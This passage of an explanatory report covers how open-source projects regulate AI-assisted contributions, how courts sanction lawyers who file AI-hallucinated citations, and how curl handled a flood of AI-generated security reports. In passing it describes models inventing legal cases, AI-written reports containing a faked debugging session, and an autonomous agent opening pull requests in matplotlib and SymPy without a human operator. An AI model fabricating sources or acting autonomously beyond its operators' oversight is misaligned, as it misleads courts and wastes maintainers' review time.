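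The groups overlap, since 43% of the 40 projects that accept AI code under conditions also exclude some kinds of AI input, such as fully generated pull requests or unverified security reports. The researchers disagreed most often over whether a project had special rules for AI or only restated its general standards.

Half of those 40 projects ask for evidence along with the code. Kornia, a computer vision library, requires contributors to paste in logs of tests they ran on their own machines and cite an existing library that their implementation follows. A test log lets others see the test results, but it doesn't prove that anyone read the code.

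Yang and colleagues argue that maintainers should identify their problem before choosing a rule. Projects that are short of reviewers may not need special rules for AI, since limits on the size and scope of changes could be enough. If the concern is copyright, stricter testing will not help, because tests cannot show where code came from.

### Why some projects refuse AI code

Copyright is the reason for two of the best-known bans. NetBSD's developers, who make an operating system, presume that code from a language model is "tainted", and nobody may commit it without written approval from the project's core team. The maintainers of QEMU, a hardware emulator, decline any contribution they believe contains or derives from AI output, because they consider the law on its copyright and licensing unsettled. A contributor who understands every line of generated code may still not know whether the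 model reproduced somebody else's work.

The Developer Certificate of Origin is a statement in which contributors certify that they have the right to submit their code. It works much like a lawyer's signature on a filing, and some maintainers doubt that anyone can honestly sign it for a model's output. OpenJDK, which develops the open-source version of Java, lets contributors use AI privately to understand, debug and review code, but forbids them to submit what it writes.

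Projects that ban AI contributions cite workload and code quality more often than copyright. Of the 42 such projects that Robles and German studied, 34 cited the burden on maintainers, 33 code quality, and 24 copyright or licensing. Fifteen cited the certificate of origin, 15 trust within the community, and 14 the loss of learning. Eight objected on ethical grounds, including AI's energy use and the working conditions of the people who label its training data, and three cited security. The distinction between a ban and a condition is not sharp in this data, since the media server Jellyfin, one of the examples given for the quality objection, accepts AI-assisted code if the contributor cleans it up.

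A ban on AI contributions saves reviewers time only if contributors obey it or maintainers can recognise AI-written code. When the maintainers of the programming language Zig moved from GitHub to a rival site, Codeberg, they expected fewer violations of their ban because GitHub had been promoting its AI tools so heavily. They also review a newcomer's first patch to help develop a future colleague, and they think the review can't do that if a model wrote the patch, however good the model is.

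Robles and German attribute 18 of the bans mainly to quality concerns, 16 to legal uncertainty and 8 to ethics. They expect some projects in the first two groups to reconsider if models improve or the law becomes clearer, and think the third group is less likely to change.

### How LLVM wrote its policy

LLVM is a collection of tools for building compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions a machine can run. Its sponsors include Apple, Google and Nvidia. The project settled its AI policy in public. Members argued about it in four forum threads between May 2024 and February 2026, and Savva (2026) analysed 195 replies from those threads in *Negotiating AI in Open Source Software Communities*.

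The first proposal let contributors use AI as long as they took responsibility for the result and did not submit clear copies of copyrighted material. Some reviewers replied that they would have to ask people whether they had written their own code, with no way to verify the answer. One asked for contributors to disclose AI use but stressed that they were not requesting a ban. Another participant said that copyright law was unsettled. A senior member answered that reviewers had never been expected to investigate whether a patch infringed copyright, and that AI did not change this.

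In September 2025, a participant in the discussion cited a newcomer's pull request as an example of how beginners with AI were overwhelming reviewers. The newcomer replied that they had spent days planning and reviewing the code, and edited the pull request to disclose the AI use. They blamed its weaknesses on inexperience, as they had written it within three months of graduating. Another participant, who couldn't program but wanted to contribute with AI's help, asked whether people like them were a burden. Others wanted to ban AI contributions because of their poor quality, and one worried that the rules might reward dishonesty.

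A full draft titled "start small, no slop" appeared in October. Members argued most about its use of the word "extractive" for contributions that take more of the reviewers' time than they are worth. Supporters wanted grounds for rejecting such work. Critics pointed out that people without much expertise cannot know in advance which contributions reviewers will consider extractive. One senior member still wanted a complete ban, and another wanted stricter rules for newcomers than for established contributors.

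The version that succeeded, posted in December, centered on keeping a "human in the loop". People may use any tool they like, but they must read and review everything a model wrote before asking anyone else to look at it. They must also label contributions with substantial AI content and be able to answer questions about their work. LLVM applies the same idea to reviewing, so automated tools may not post comments that no human has checked. One member objected that people come to own their work by collaborating on it, and that the project should not demand full ownership from the start. But most members had come to support the policy by then. In January, Reid Kleckner, the developer who proposed it, reported positive feedback from the project's council (Kleckner, 2026, *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*), and the council later accepted the policy.

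Over the four threads, a general statement that contributors were responsible became a list of things they had to do. Accountability and protecting reviewers' time were concerns in all four. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* explains that nuisance contributions had always existed, but developers had managed without a formal rule until AI increased the number of these contributions in 2025. The unwritten norm had presumably worked because writing a plausible patch took effort, which deterred most people who weren't serious.

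The policy also forbids using AI on tasks labelled "good first issue". LLVM's maintainers set these small jobs aside so that newcomers can get to know the code. They are rarely urgent, so a quick AI fix gains the project little and uses up a chance for somebody to learn. Savva connects the rule to how the project finds its reviewers. Experienced members often spend more time correcting beginners' work than the work is worth, because some beginners later become reviewers. If a newcomer passes the corrections to a model, the reviewer is no longer teaching anyone. The rule was still in the policy that LLVM shipped with version 23.1.0. Robles and German found similar protection in only six of 209 projects, including Firefox.

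### How the rules travel

Maintainers read one another's rules while drafting their own. Yang and colleagues found 37 projects by screening popular repositories and another 30 by following links, many of which were in discussions where maintainers had added or changed their rules. Participants in the LLVM threads cited Fedora, curl and NetBSD, and one reported that IREE, another compiler project, had also adopted the human-in-the-loop rule.

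Some projects copy the wording too. The policies of uv and rust-analyzer, tools for Python and Rust programmers, require a human in the loop "due to the foundational nature of our projects". The database project CloudNativePG and Mastodon both call the human contributor "the sole party responsible for the contribution". RustPython's disclosure rule is almost identical to Ghostty's. Yang's and Hora's teams quote these policies, but the shared wording doesn't show who copied whom. It does suggest that a project can adopt a rule without repeating the argument that produced it, so the number of projects with the same rule overstates how many communities have thought it through.

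A common file name, AI_POLICY.md, is beginning to make the rules easier to find. But only 33 of the 2,000 repositories that Hora and colleagues searched had a dedicated policy file, while 228 put their rules in a general guide for contributors. Some of these repositories were also among the 34 that had rules in the files that coding agents read for instructions. JabRef, a reference manager, uses such a file to instruct agents never to commit generated code without human review. Rules in these files reach contributors who never open the guide, provided that their agent follows the file.

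Foundations, which support many projects at once, offer guidance that others can adapt. In 2023 the Apache Software Foundation recommended that contributors label AI-written changes "Generated-by". The OpenInfra Foundation later adopted the label, made it compulsory and added a second one, "Assisted-By", for lighter use. Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, point out that OpenInfra's version was stricter than the original. This is only one example of a rule becoming stricter as it spread. Apache had said that its guidance would need revising, and OpenInfra in effect revised it.

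Manita and Amari compared six policies with the EU's AI Act and with risk frameworks from the US and international standards bodies, scoring each policy out of 30. LLVM scored highest with 20 and the Linux Foundation lowest with 7, largely because the Linux Foundation's guidance deals with licensing and leaves human oversight to individual projects. They argue that LLVM requires more of people than the AI Act does. The Act requires that humans be able to oversee high-risk systems, but not that they show they understand the output. The comparison is loose, since the Act regulates companies that provide or use AI systems, not volunteers who submit patches. Manita and Amari also claim that LLVM's contributors must answer reviewers' questions without going back to the AI, but the passage they quote does not say this. Their point that none of the six policies or the official frameworks limits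 how much work submitters can impose on reviewers is better supported. Some other projects do set limits, such as Kilo Code's cap.

### The dispute over labels

Programmers can end the description of a change with a labelled line, called a trailer, that software can read. Some coding agents automatically add one that begins "Co-authored-by" and names the agent. Apache Kafka accepts either "Co-authored-by" or "Generated-by". RustPython forbids "Co-authored-by" and requires "Assisted-by", followed by the tool and the model version. The maintainers of Requests, a popular Python library, tell contributors to remove any AI co-author and take ownership of every line.

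Critics of "Co-authored-by" object that an author must be able to answer for the code and hold rights in it, and a model can do neither. The Linux kernel project changed its policy because of a different objection. According to Hora and colleagues, contributors no longer have to name the model, and the stated reason was to "avoid free advertising to proprietary software companies". The policy still favours attribution as a way to track how AI's role is changing.

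Labels serve different purposes, which helps explain the lack of agreement. A reviewer deciding how closely to read a change needs to know how much of it AI wrote, more than which tool was used. Someone tracing a copyright problem years later may need the exact tool and version, stored permanently with the code. If the aim is accountability, the contributor's name is enough. Projects mix these purposes. Of the 122 disclosure requirements that Hora and colleagues recorded, 56 were for a description of how the contributor used AI, 40 for the name of the tool, 16 for the extent of use and 9 for the model version.

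Contributors also have to judge when disclosure applies. Many policies ask for it only when AI use was "significant" or "substantial", without defining either word. The developers of the Godot game engine presume that changes under 15 lines are trivial. Kornia asks contributors to label their work as human-written, AI-assisted or AI-generated, and promises not to punish anyone who confuses the last two. ClickHouse, a database project, doesn't require disclosure and treats AI as an ordinary tool, like a keyboard.

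As in court, disclosure rules depend on people being honest. Deno, a project that makes software for running JavaScript programs, promises not to penalize contributors for using AI but rejects pull requests on suspicion of undisclosed use. That gives contributors a reason to be honest, but a careful one who hides AI use may never arouse suspicion.

### Rules still under revision

Hora and colleagues followed 92 dedicated policy files from the 10,000 most popular repositories. Eight dated from 2025 and 84 from 2026, and maintainers had revised 51% of them by the time of the study. The median length of the revised files grew from 45 lines to 50. Maintainers rarely explained their edits, but they gave a clear reason in 31 messages. Eight of these edits concerned the quality of contributions, seven disclosure and five human accountability. Another five made the policy easier to find, three restricted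 AI use further and three extended the rules to new activities, such as AI-written reviews. At least one project, the network documentation tool NetBox, relaxed its rules by replacing its ban on AI-generated pull requests with guidance for agents.

In Yang and colleagues' sample, the median project had adopted its policy by November 2025. The rules are slightly older than the dates suggest, because some maintainers moved existing rules into a separate file. Even so, the norm seems to be in Finnemore and Sikkink's first or second stage, because projects are imitating one another quickly but still arguing about what the rule should be.

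Some revisions respond to unforeseen cases. In February 2026 an autonomous agent submitted pull requests to two Python projects, matplotlib and SymPy. Matplotlib's maintainers had already prohibited such agents and rejected the pull request under that rule. SymPy had adopted its policy only a few weeks earlier, on the assumption that a human would be operating the tool. Manita, one of the two researchers who later compared the policies, proposed an amendment to cover agents, but SymPy had not adopted it by May.

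Neither of the Hora studies measures whether contributors follow the rules. *We Permit the Use of AI* summarises a separate study of 385 policies by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich, who found more disclosure and fuller review discussions in projects that had adopted a policy. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a similar finding as an association, so the policies may not be the cause. Projects that take review seriously may be more likely to write one. More disclosure also would not show that people check their code more carefully. LLVM members soon disagreed over whether a change that had entered the code with undisclosed AI use broke the project's new policy, partly because the wording on disclosure was unclear. One member complained that the project's own maintainers weren't following the policy.

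## Whether court sanctions make lawyers check

Judges can fine lawyers, make them pay the other side's legal costs, or suspend them from practice. These penalties are harsher than those of open-source maintainers, who can close a pull request or ban the person who sent it. If penalties get people to check AI output, the effect should therefore be easiest to find in the courts. The fullest record of what courts have done is a public database that Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started in spring 2025 to find out whether hallucinations, such as invented cases, were a problem in court. It held 116 cases when Willison wrote about it that May.

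### What the database counts

Charlotin includes a decision in his database if the court discussed AI use in more than a passing reference and found, or at least implied, that somebody had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, although he makes exceptions for some decisions that left the use of AI unconfirmed. Many of the listed decisions contain only a warning, with no punishment, and AI was not always to blame. In *Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual*, a Missouri insurance case, one side blamed its false citations on typing errors and poor eyesight. The judge didn't find this credible but later accepted a technical audit that pointed to a human source, as Charlotin notes in the entry.

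The list grew quickly, but the pace has slowed. In mid-December 2025, eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases* (2025) counted 15 decisions from 2023, 53 from 2024 and 622 from 2025. The total passed 1,500 in May 2026 and reached 2,184 by 10 October and, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), 2,334 by late November. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth.

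### Who gets caught

Most of the people caught are not lawyers. Vaquill, a legal data vendor, downloaded the database in October 2026 and counted 1,492 US entries, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The lawyers' share is smaller in a separate list of confirmed and suspected British incidents kept by the barrister Matthew Lee. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally attributed 64% of the 100 entries to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers or their firms. He warns that these figures describe his collection and are not error rates.

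Judges have less power to deter people who represent themselves, because these people have no licence to lose and usually get only a warning or a small fine, which in several US cases was $100. Professional sanctions can therefore influence only a minority of the people on the list. But the number of US entries involving lawyers has grown. Vaquill found 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

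For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn read the orders in 114 US cases decided between June 2023 and early October 2025 and looked up the size of each lawyer's firm. The cases involved 129 firms and government offices, of which about 90% were solo practices (65) or firms with 2 to 25 lawyers (51). Only eleven firms were larger, two of them with more than a thousand lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. Most orders did not name the AI tool, but ChatGPT appeared in 18 of the 34 that did.

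The 90% figure doesn't show that small practices are more careless. Pfefferkorn describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices, but gives no figures on how many briefs they file. Excluding the two government offices, her sample contains 116 small practices and 11 larger firms. If, for illustration, small practices file 80% of all briefs, their briefs were roughly 2.6 times as likely to end up in the sample as those from larger firms. At 90%, the ratio is about 1.2, and at 95%, briefs from small practices were less likely to be in the sample. Larger firms may also be better able to correct a mistake before a judge writes about it, which would keep it out of the database.

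### What the lawyers said

In September 2025 the news site 404 Media published an article on how 18 lawyers caught using AI explained themselves. Pfefferkorn, who took the idea for her study from it, says it shows lawyers struggling with heavy caseloads, illness and caring for relatives, and with colleagues and staff they could not always trust. She points out that lawyers had these problems before AI. AI tools seemed to offer relief from the pressure, but they also created a new way to make mistakes.

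Court records contain more specific explanations. A Texas lawyer said that his law clerk had used AI and failed to verify the citations. A lawyer in an Illinois bankruptcy case said he hadn't known that ChatGPT could invent cases, and disputed that this was common knowledge. In July 2025 the judge replied that any lawyer still unaware of the danger was "living in a cloud", and fined him $5,500. Counsel in *United States v. Farris* used CoCounsel, a product sold to lawyers, and the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court said that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal suppliers. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research*, an Oklahoma case, the lawyer asked ChatGPT to make his writing more persuasive and did not recheck the citations after it altered them.

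A larger fine would not help equally in all of these cases. It might deter a lawyer who knows the risk and skips the check to save an hour. The Illinois lawyer lacked information, which a published order can supply to others whether the fine is $500 or $5,000. The Texas lawyer needed a procedure for reviewing his clerk's work, and the lawyer in *Mattox* needed to check at a later stage. Penalties could still encourage firms to set up such procedures, but only if the people in charge think the problem could happen to them.

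### The range of penalties

Most entries involving lawyers carry no recorded financial penalty. Vaquill found an amount above one dollar in 158 of the 587 US entries, with a median of $3,000, and a professional sanction in 116. The amounts include both fines and awards of legal costs, and the costs can be far larger than the fines. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) found that fines on individual lawyers in federal Rule 11 cases had ranged from $250 to $7,500, while the largest award of costs was $85,567.75. In *Lewis v. Eagle County*, a Colorado case, the judge fined the lawyer $3,000 and later added $25,000 in costs.

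Rule 11's procedure helps explain why the larger awards are rare. Judges have usually started these proceedings themselves, and the rule then provides for a fine paid to the court. The other side can recover its legal fees under the rule only if it files its own motion for sanctions. Before filing, it must notify the lawyer at fault and give them 21 days, known as the safe harbour, to withdraw or correct the paper. A lawyer who does so avoids sanctions under the motion, and the opponent who found the false citations recovers nothing. Judges can avoid some of these limits by using other powers, including a federal statute on lawyers who needlessly multiply proceedings.

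Courts also impose penalties other than fines. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance dispute after finding fictitious citations in three filings, and ordered payment of up to $10,000 towards the other side's costs. An Illinois appeals court made a lawyer give up the $6,925.62 he had earned on an appeal over the termination of parental rights, and pay another $1,000. Taking away the fee removes whatever the lawyer gained by skipping the work.

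### How concealment raises the penalty

Judges often explain a severe penalty by what the lawyer did after the false citations came to light.

| Case | What the lawyers did | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado, November 2023 | Found the problem before a hearing, kept quiet and falsely blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served and the rest on probation |
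| *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*, Florida, July 2025 | Kept filing fabrications after a warning, and tried to blame a paralegal | $85,567.75 in costs and referral to the state bar |
| *Johnson v. Dunn*, Alabama, July 2025 | Confessed and apologised | Public reprimand, removal from the case and referral to the bar |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, December 2025 and March 2026 | Deleted fake cases but left the legal claims they had supported | $110,204.38, the largest US amount involving a lawyer in Vaquill's count |
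| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit, February 2026 | Did not accept responsibility and was not forthcoming | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, June 2026 | Asked to correct the filing without disclosing AI use or apologising | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from practice before that court |

The judges in *Fletcher* wrote that they would probably have sanctioned a more forthcoming lawyer less severely. The judges in *Lnu* made a similar remark, and told lawyers who discover an error to alert the court and their opponents immediately and to disclose its source. These remarks about what the judges would have done are good evidence of how they wanted other lawyers to behave, but they don't show how much being forthcoming reduces a sanction.

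Two cases from the same month allow a rough comparison of penalties. In *Jackson v. Auto-Owners*, a Georgia lawyer cited nine non-existent cases, admitted it, apologised and explained that the office had been going through staff changes. The judge imposed a $1,000 fine, a course on AI ethics, and $6,462.40 in costs. Charlotin also records nine fabricated cases in *ByoPlanet*, where the lawyer told the court that he had prepared some documents under time pressure, although he had almost two weeks left before the deadline. He paid more than ten times as much. Some of the difference arose because his false citations were spread over four related lawsuits, which gave the defendants more filings to answer.

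A correction can be a form of concealment. In *Couvrette*, the judge called the deletion of the fake cases a cover-up rather than a correction. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes something similar by a Delaware lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd*. The day after the defendants complained of invented quotations, the lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a corrected brief. The lawyer had removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Anyone who had read the cases would have had to rewrite those descriptions, which suggests that the lawyer still hadn't read them.

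*Johnson v. Dunn* shows that honesty does not guarantee a mild penalty. The judge accepted that the lawyers had apologised profusely, but wrote that their opponents and the court had spent time and money on the fabrications. When the lawyers argued that real cases supported the same legal points, she called that "a stroke of pure luck". She refused to reduce the penalty for it, because doing so would tempt lawyers who were already sure of their conclusions to skip the check. She also refused to count their embarrassment in the press as part of the punishment.

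### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that checking the 20 citations in a brief takes an hour and that the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. There is a 5% chance that the draft contains a fabrication, a 50% chance that somebody catches it after filing, and a $5,000 fine if they do. The expected penalty for skipping the check is then:

**0.05 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $125**

The expected fine is less than the $300 cost of checking, so a lawyer who cared only about the fine would skip the check. If the court instead made the lawyer pay $50,000 of the other side's fees, the expected penalty would be $1,250 and checking would be worthwhile. The break-even penalty is $12,000, four times the median amount in Vaquill's count. This assumes that an hour's check finds every fabrication.

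The break-even penalty depends heavily on the chance of getting caught, so lawyers have less financial reason to check when their opponent is less able to spot errors. In *Cojom v. Roblen*, a Connecticut case, the opponent had no lawyer, and the judge observed that nobody on that side could have pointed out the three invented cases. The court found them itself and fined the lawyer $500. If the chance of detection against such opponents is 10% rather than 50%, the penalty would have to be $60,000 for checking to pay for itself.

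Better models also weaken the incentive to check. If only 0.5% of drafts contain a fabrication, the break-even penalty rises to $120,000. This is partly acceptable, because each check finds less and protects fewer people. But a fine that was large enough to make lawyers check the output of 2023 models may be too small for models that seldom invent cases.

Making the check cheaper may do more than raising the fine. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes free tools that the non-profit Free Law Project builds for comparing AI's work with court records. If a tool could confirm in five minutes that all 20 cases exist, the check would cost $25, and even the $5,000 fine would justify it. This would change the lawyer's incentive as much as making the penalty twelve times larger. The lawyer would still have to do part of the hour's reading, because a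 look-up exposes only invented cases.

The example leaves out much of what a lawyer stands to lose. Clients may leave, the argument may fail along with its citations, and a suspension can cost far more than a fine. The judge in *ByoPlanet* mentioned such indirect losses in justifying the large award, since lawyers in other cases had suffered them without paying much in money. If these losses amount to even $15,000, the lawyer in the example already has enough reason to check. Lawyers who still don't check probably think the risk is close to zero, rather than knowingly accepting it. A lawyer who puts the chance of a fabrication at one in a thousand would see a $50,000 penalty as an expected loss of $25, and would skip the hour's check under either regime.

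### Whether heavier penalties would work

Rodriguez, who teaches legal writing at Brooklyn Law School, argues that Rule 11 is failing to deter lawyers. *Mata v. Avianca* was supposed to be a warning, but he lists 50 other federal cases, from the same period or later, in which courts considered Rule 11 and hallucinated content. Those cases led to more than forty sanctions on lawyers. He quotes an Indiana judge's remark that earlier sanctions "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent". He thinks the penalties are too small and too uncertain compared with the time and money that lawyers can save with AI.

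Part of the uncertainty comes from disagreement among the federal appeals courts over the standard for sanctions that a judge raises without a motion from the other side. Most ask whether a reasonable lawyer would have acted the same way. The Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits require conduct "akin to contempt", and the Second Circuit requires bad faith, the test Castel had to use in *Mata*. In *United States v. Cohen*, a 2024 New York case, the lawyer David Schwartz (not the Schwartz of *Mata*) filed a motion citing three invented cases that his client, Michael Cohen, had given him. Schwartz had assumed that another lawyer found them. The judge called this "extreme carelessness" at most and concluded that he could not impose sanctions.

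Rodriguez proposes four changes to the rule. It would spell out what a reasonable inquiry into AI output involves, and judges would apply the reasonable-lawyer test everywhere. Judges could also award fees to the injured side more freely, without requiring it to follow the motion procedure. The safe harbour would no longer cover hallucinated authorities, giving opponents a reason to report them to the court at once.

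The usual objection to harsh sanctions is that they are out of proportion to an honest mistake. Rule 11 limits a sanction to what is enough to deter the lawyer and others in a similar position. The rule's history, as Rodriguez's article recounts it, gives another reason for caution. In 1983 the drafters made sanctions mandatory. Critics complained that this was too severe, discouraged lawyers from trying new legal arguments, and produced many side disputes over sanctions. Ten years later the drafters made sanctions optional again and added the safe harbour. The concern about new arguments doesn't apply to fabricated citations, since no legitimate argument requires citing a case that doesn't exist. But the side disputes could easily return, because lawyers also argue about whether a quotation is false or merely careless, and whether a description of a case is wrong.

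Heavy penalties for everyone would also give lawyers less reason to admit errors, because one who apologises on the first day would pay as much as one who hides the error for months. The proposal to remove the safe harbour has the same problem. It would stop lawyers from leaving their opponents with the bill, but would also remove the protection that now encourages them to withdraw a false citation within 21 days. A rule that let lawyers avoid the fine by correcting the filing, but made them pay for the other side's work, would keep that encouragement and let opponents recover more of their costs than the safe harbour does.

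Rodriguez is most convincing on legal fees. An award of fees grows with the work that the false citations caused, so a lawyer who immediately admits a single error pays far less than one who defends it through several filings. The possibility of an award also gives the other side a reason to look for false citations, which raises the chance of detection. His case for the reasonable-lawyer test is also strong, since the 1983 drafters had already rejected good faith as an excuse for failing to inquire. The case for larger fines is weaker. The lawyers' own explanations suggest that many did not expect checking to reveal errors, and a solo practitioner may be unable to pay a fine that would be trivial for a large firm.

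There is little direct evidence on whether sanctions change the behaviour of the lawyers who receive them. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers in more than one of her 114 cases, including a family-court lawyer who appeared in four within 30 days. The Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to repeat the mistake and then did, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. When a New York judge questioned another lawyer about a false quotation, the lawyer filed a response containing a false quotation from *Mata* itself. These examples show that getting caught doesn't always make a lawyer check. The other lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared only once. They may have started checking, but it's also possible that nobody caught their next mistake or that too little time had passed for one.

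### What the counts can show

Rodriguez, like the judges he quotes, treats the rising number of cases as evidence that deterrence has failed. But the number of cases in the database depends on at least five things:

- how many filings lawyers and others prepare with AI
- how often the AI's draft contains a fabrication
- how often the person filing it fails to catch the fabrication
- how often somebody in court notices and the judge writes about it
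- how often Charlotin finds the decision

A verification norm directly changes only how often people catch fabrications before filing. If ten times as many filings used AI and people missed half as large a share of the fabrications, the list would grow five times as fast even though checking had improved.

AI use has grown. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at private US firms used generative AI at work. Among law students working at firms over the summer, the share rose from 80% in 2025 to 96% in 2026, according to a survey cited by Hicks. Courts have also begun to expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations, so errors are more likely to be caught. Charlotin finds decisions through referrals and automated tools, and he had no database before April 2025. His count can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many filings use AI.

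eDiscovery Today rejects the idea that better detection explains the growth. If it did, the article argues, people would by now have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. This is a fair point about searching, because old decisions remain available and few of them mention invented cases. It works less well for what happened in court at the time. A judge in 2023 who couldn't find a cited case may have ignored it without mentioning AI, and no later search would turn that up. The number of fabrications in court filings probably did rise steeply. That still doesn't reveal whether the average lawyer was checking less.

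The same caution applies to the fall in 2026. Charlotin told Robert that better AI models and tools largely explained it. If so, there are fewer fabrications to catch, and lawyers may be checking only as much as before, or less. Some of the fall may also disappear as Charlotin adds older decisions. In December 2025 eDiscovery Today counted 690 cases from 2023 to 2025, but subtracting Robert's quarterly figures from the November 2026 total leaves 944 from before 2026. Only a few of the extra 254 can date from the last two weeks of December, so most must be older decisions added later. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

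Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered", and doesn't regard hallucinations as a major problem. He has less reason than most to play them down, since he has developed an automated checker for legal references. Lee is more concerned. He had expected the technology to have solved the problem by now, but his list of British cases has grown from two or three in early 2025 to 100. The two views are compatible if fabricated citations are rare among all filings but common enough to take up judges' time.

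Researchers could test whether lawyers are checking more by drawing a random sample of filings from each year, including those that nobody challenged, and looking up every citation. They would also need to know which filings used AI and how often that year's models invented cases. If false citations fell by more than improvements in the models could explain, that would be evidence of more checking. To tell whether sanctions had caused it, researchers would need to compare courts with different penalties.

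## What projects do when checking costs more than producing

A judge can make a careless lawyer pay for the hours other people spent on invented cases. Open-source maintainers can't charge strangers for wasting their time, so they protect themselves mainly by choosing what to read.

That decision used to be easier, because a security report or a patch took effort to produce. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads the curl project, described the change in a talk at FOSDEM, a large open-source conference (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). People once spent a lot of time finding something to report, and maintainers then spent time assessing it. Now anyone can ask a model to find a flaw and make it sound horrible, then submit the answer. As with patches to LLVM, the effort had deterred most frivolous submissions, although it never proved that a report was right.

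Somebody who cares only about a reward will send a report when the chance of winning, s, times the value of the reward, R, exceeds the cost of producing the report, k:

**s × R > k**

curl's smallest reward was $500, so a reporter with a 2% chance of success could expect about $10. That is too little for a weekend's work but plenty for five minutes with a chatbot. The maintainers' time doesn't enter into the reporter's calculation. If every report had a 2% chance of being real and took two hours to assess, they would spend 100 hours for each real flaw.

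### False reports at curl

curl is a tool and software library for transferring data over the internet. Stenberg, in *The pressure* (2026), puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion, in everything from phones to kitchen equipment, so suspected security flaws take priority over almost all other work. In April 2019 the project began offering a bounty, a reward for each confirmed flaw, through HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report security problems privately. By January 2026 researchers had earned more than $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities.

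curl received bad reports before AI. Two-thirds of its first 415 reports described neither a security flaw nor an ordinary bug, but maintainers could usually dismiss them quickly. AI made them slower to dismiss. In December 2023, Stenberg received a neat report of a memory error, in good English and with a proposed fix. He read the code three times, found nothing, and spent part of the day questioning the reporter before closing the case. He said he also wasted far too much time on a May 2025 report that contained a faked debugging session and named a function curl doesn't have.

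Six years into the bounty, Stenberg counted 78 confirmed vulnerabilities in 520 reports, or 15%. He had marked only 11 reports as AI slop. For reports from 2025 onwards, the confirmed share fell below 5%. Much of the decline came from reports that were not obvious slop. Stenberg presumed that AI had also misled the people who wrote them, but that they hid it better.

The maintainers added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. They also banned offenders, but those people could open a new account the next day. Brockmeier says public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. Many reporters use pseudonyms, so they have less to lose from embarrassment than a lawyer whose name appears in a court order.

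The bounty ended on 31 January 2026. Stenberg had considered charging reporters a fee instead, which would have raised k. But he expected trouble with international payments and refunds, and thought a fee would deter some people with real findings. The project also moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub. Four days into February he thought ending the bounty might not make much difference, but by the end of the month far fewer reports were arriving.

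On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards, because GitHub's reporting system lacked tools the maintainers relied on to publish rejected reports, label slop and discuss abusive reporters among themselves. Publishing every report, valid or not, helps curl hold both reporters and its own security team to account, so the choice of platform affected which norms it could enforce.

### From false reports to true ones

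The reports had improved by April, when Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every reporter now used AI. The share of reports that were confirmed had returned to about 15 or 16%. Many of the others were also useful because they described ordinary bugs or, as Stenberg's weekly letter of 11 April noted, unclear documentation. By late May the project was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024.

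A true report takes more work than a false one. After verifying the claim, the maintainers have to judge its severity, write a fix, find out which version introduced the flaw, and publish an advisory for users. Suppose a report takes one hour if it turns out not to be a vulnerability and ten if it does. A hundred reports, 5% of them confirmed, would then take 145 hours. Two hundred reports, 15% of them confirmed, would take 470 hours, more than three times the work for twice as many reports.

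Stenberg complains in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that AI-generated reports are very long even when the problem is simple, which adds to the burden of checking them. By May his wife had begun to worry about his working hours, and he was worried about his colleagues. In July the project stopped accepting vulnerability reports, though customers with paid support kept their usual service. No company bought a support contract to get cover during the pause. The maintainers caught up on neglected features and code, and Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Several other projects took a similar break.

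In September, Luna Tong at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used its new OSS Scanner to find the kind of flaw curl's maintainers had feared. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. curl had published only two other high-severity flaws since 2021. The maintainers moved their next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October, and included fixes for 21 less serious vulnerabilities. They would have rejected Tong's report if they had refused all AI-assisted ones.

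Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub. Over 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity. Handling them in public doesn't reduce the total work, but it lets volunteers help assess reports and check fixes. Public reports also give attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users install the fix, which is why serious flaws stay private. The maintainers considered dismissing all low-severity reports but decided against it because someone else could still get a real flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

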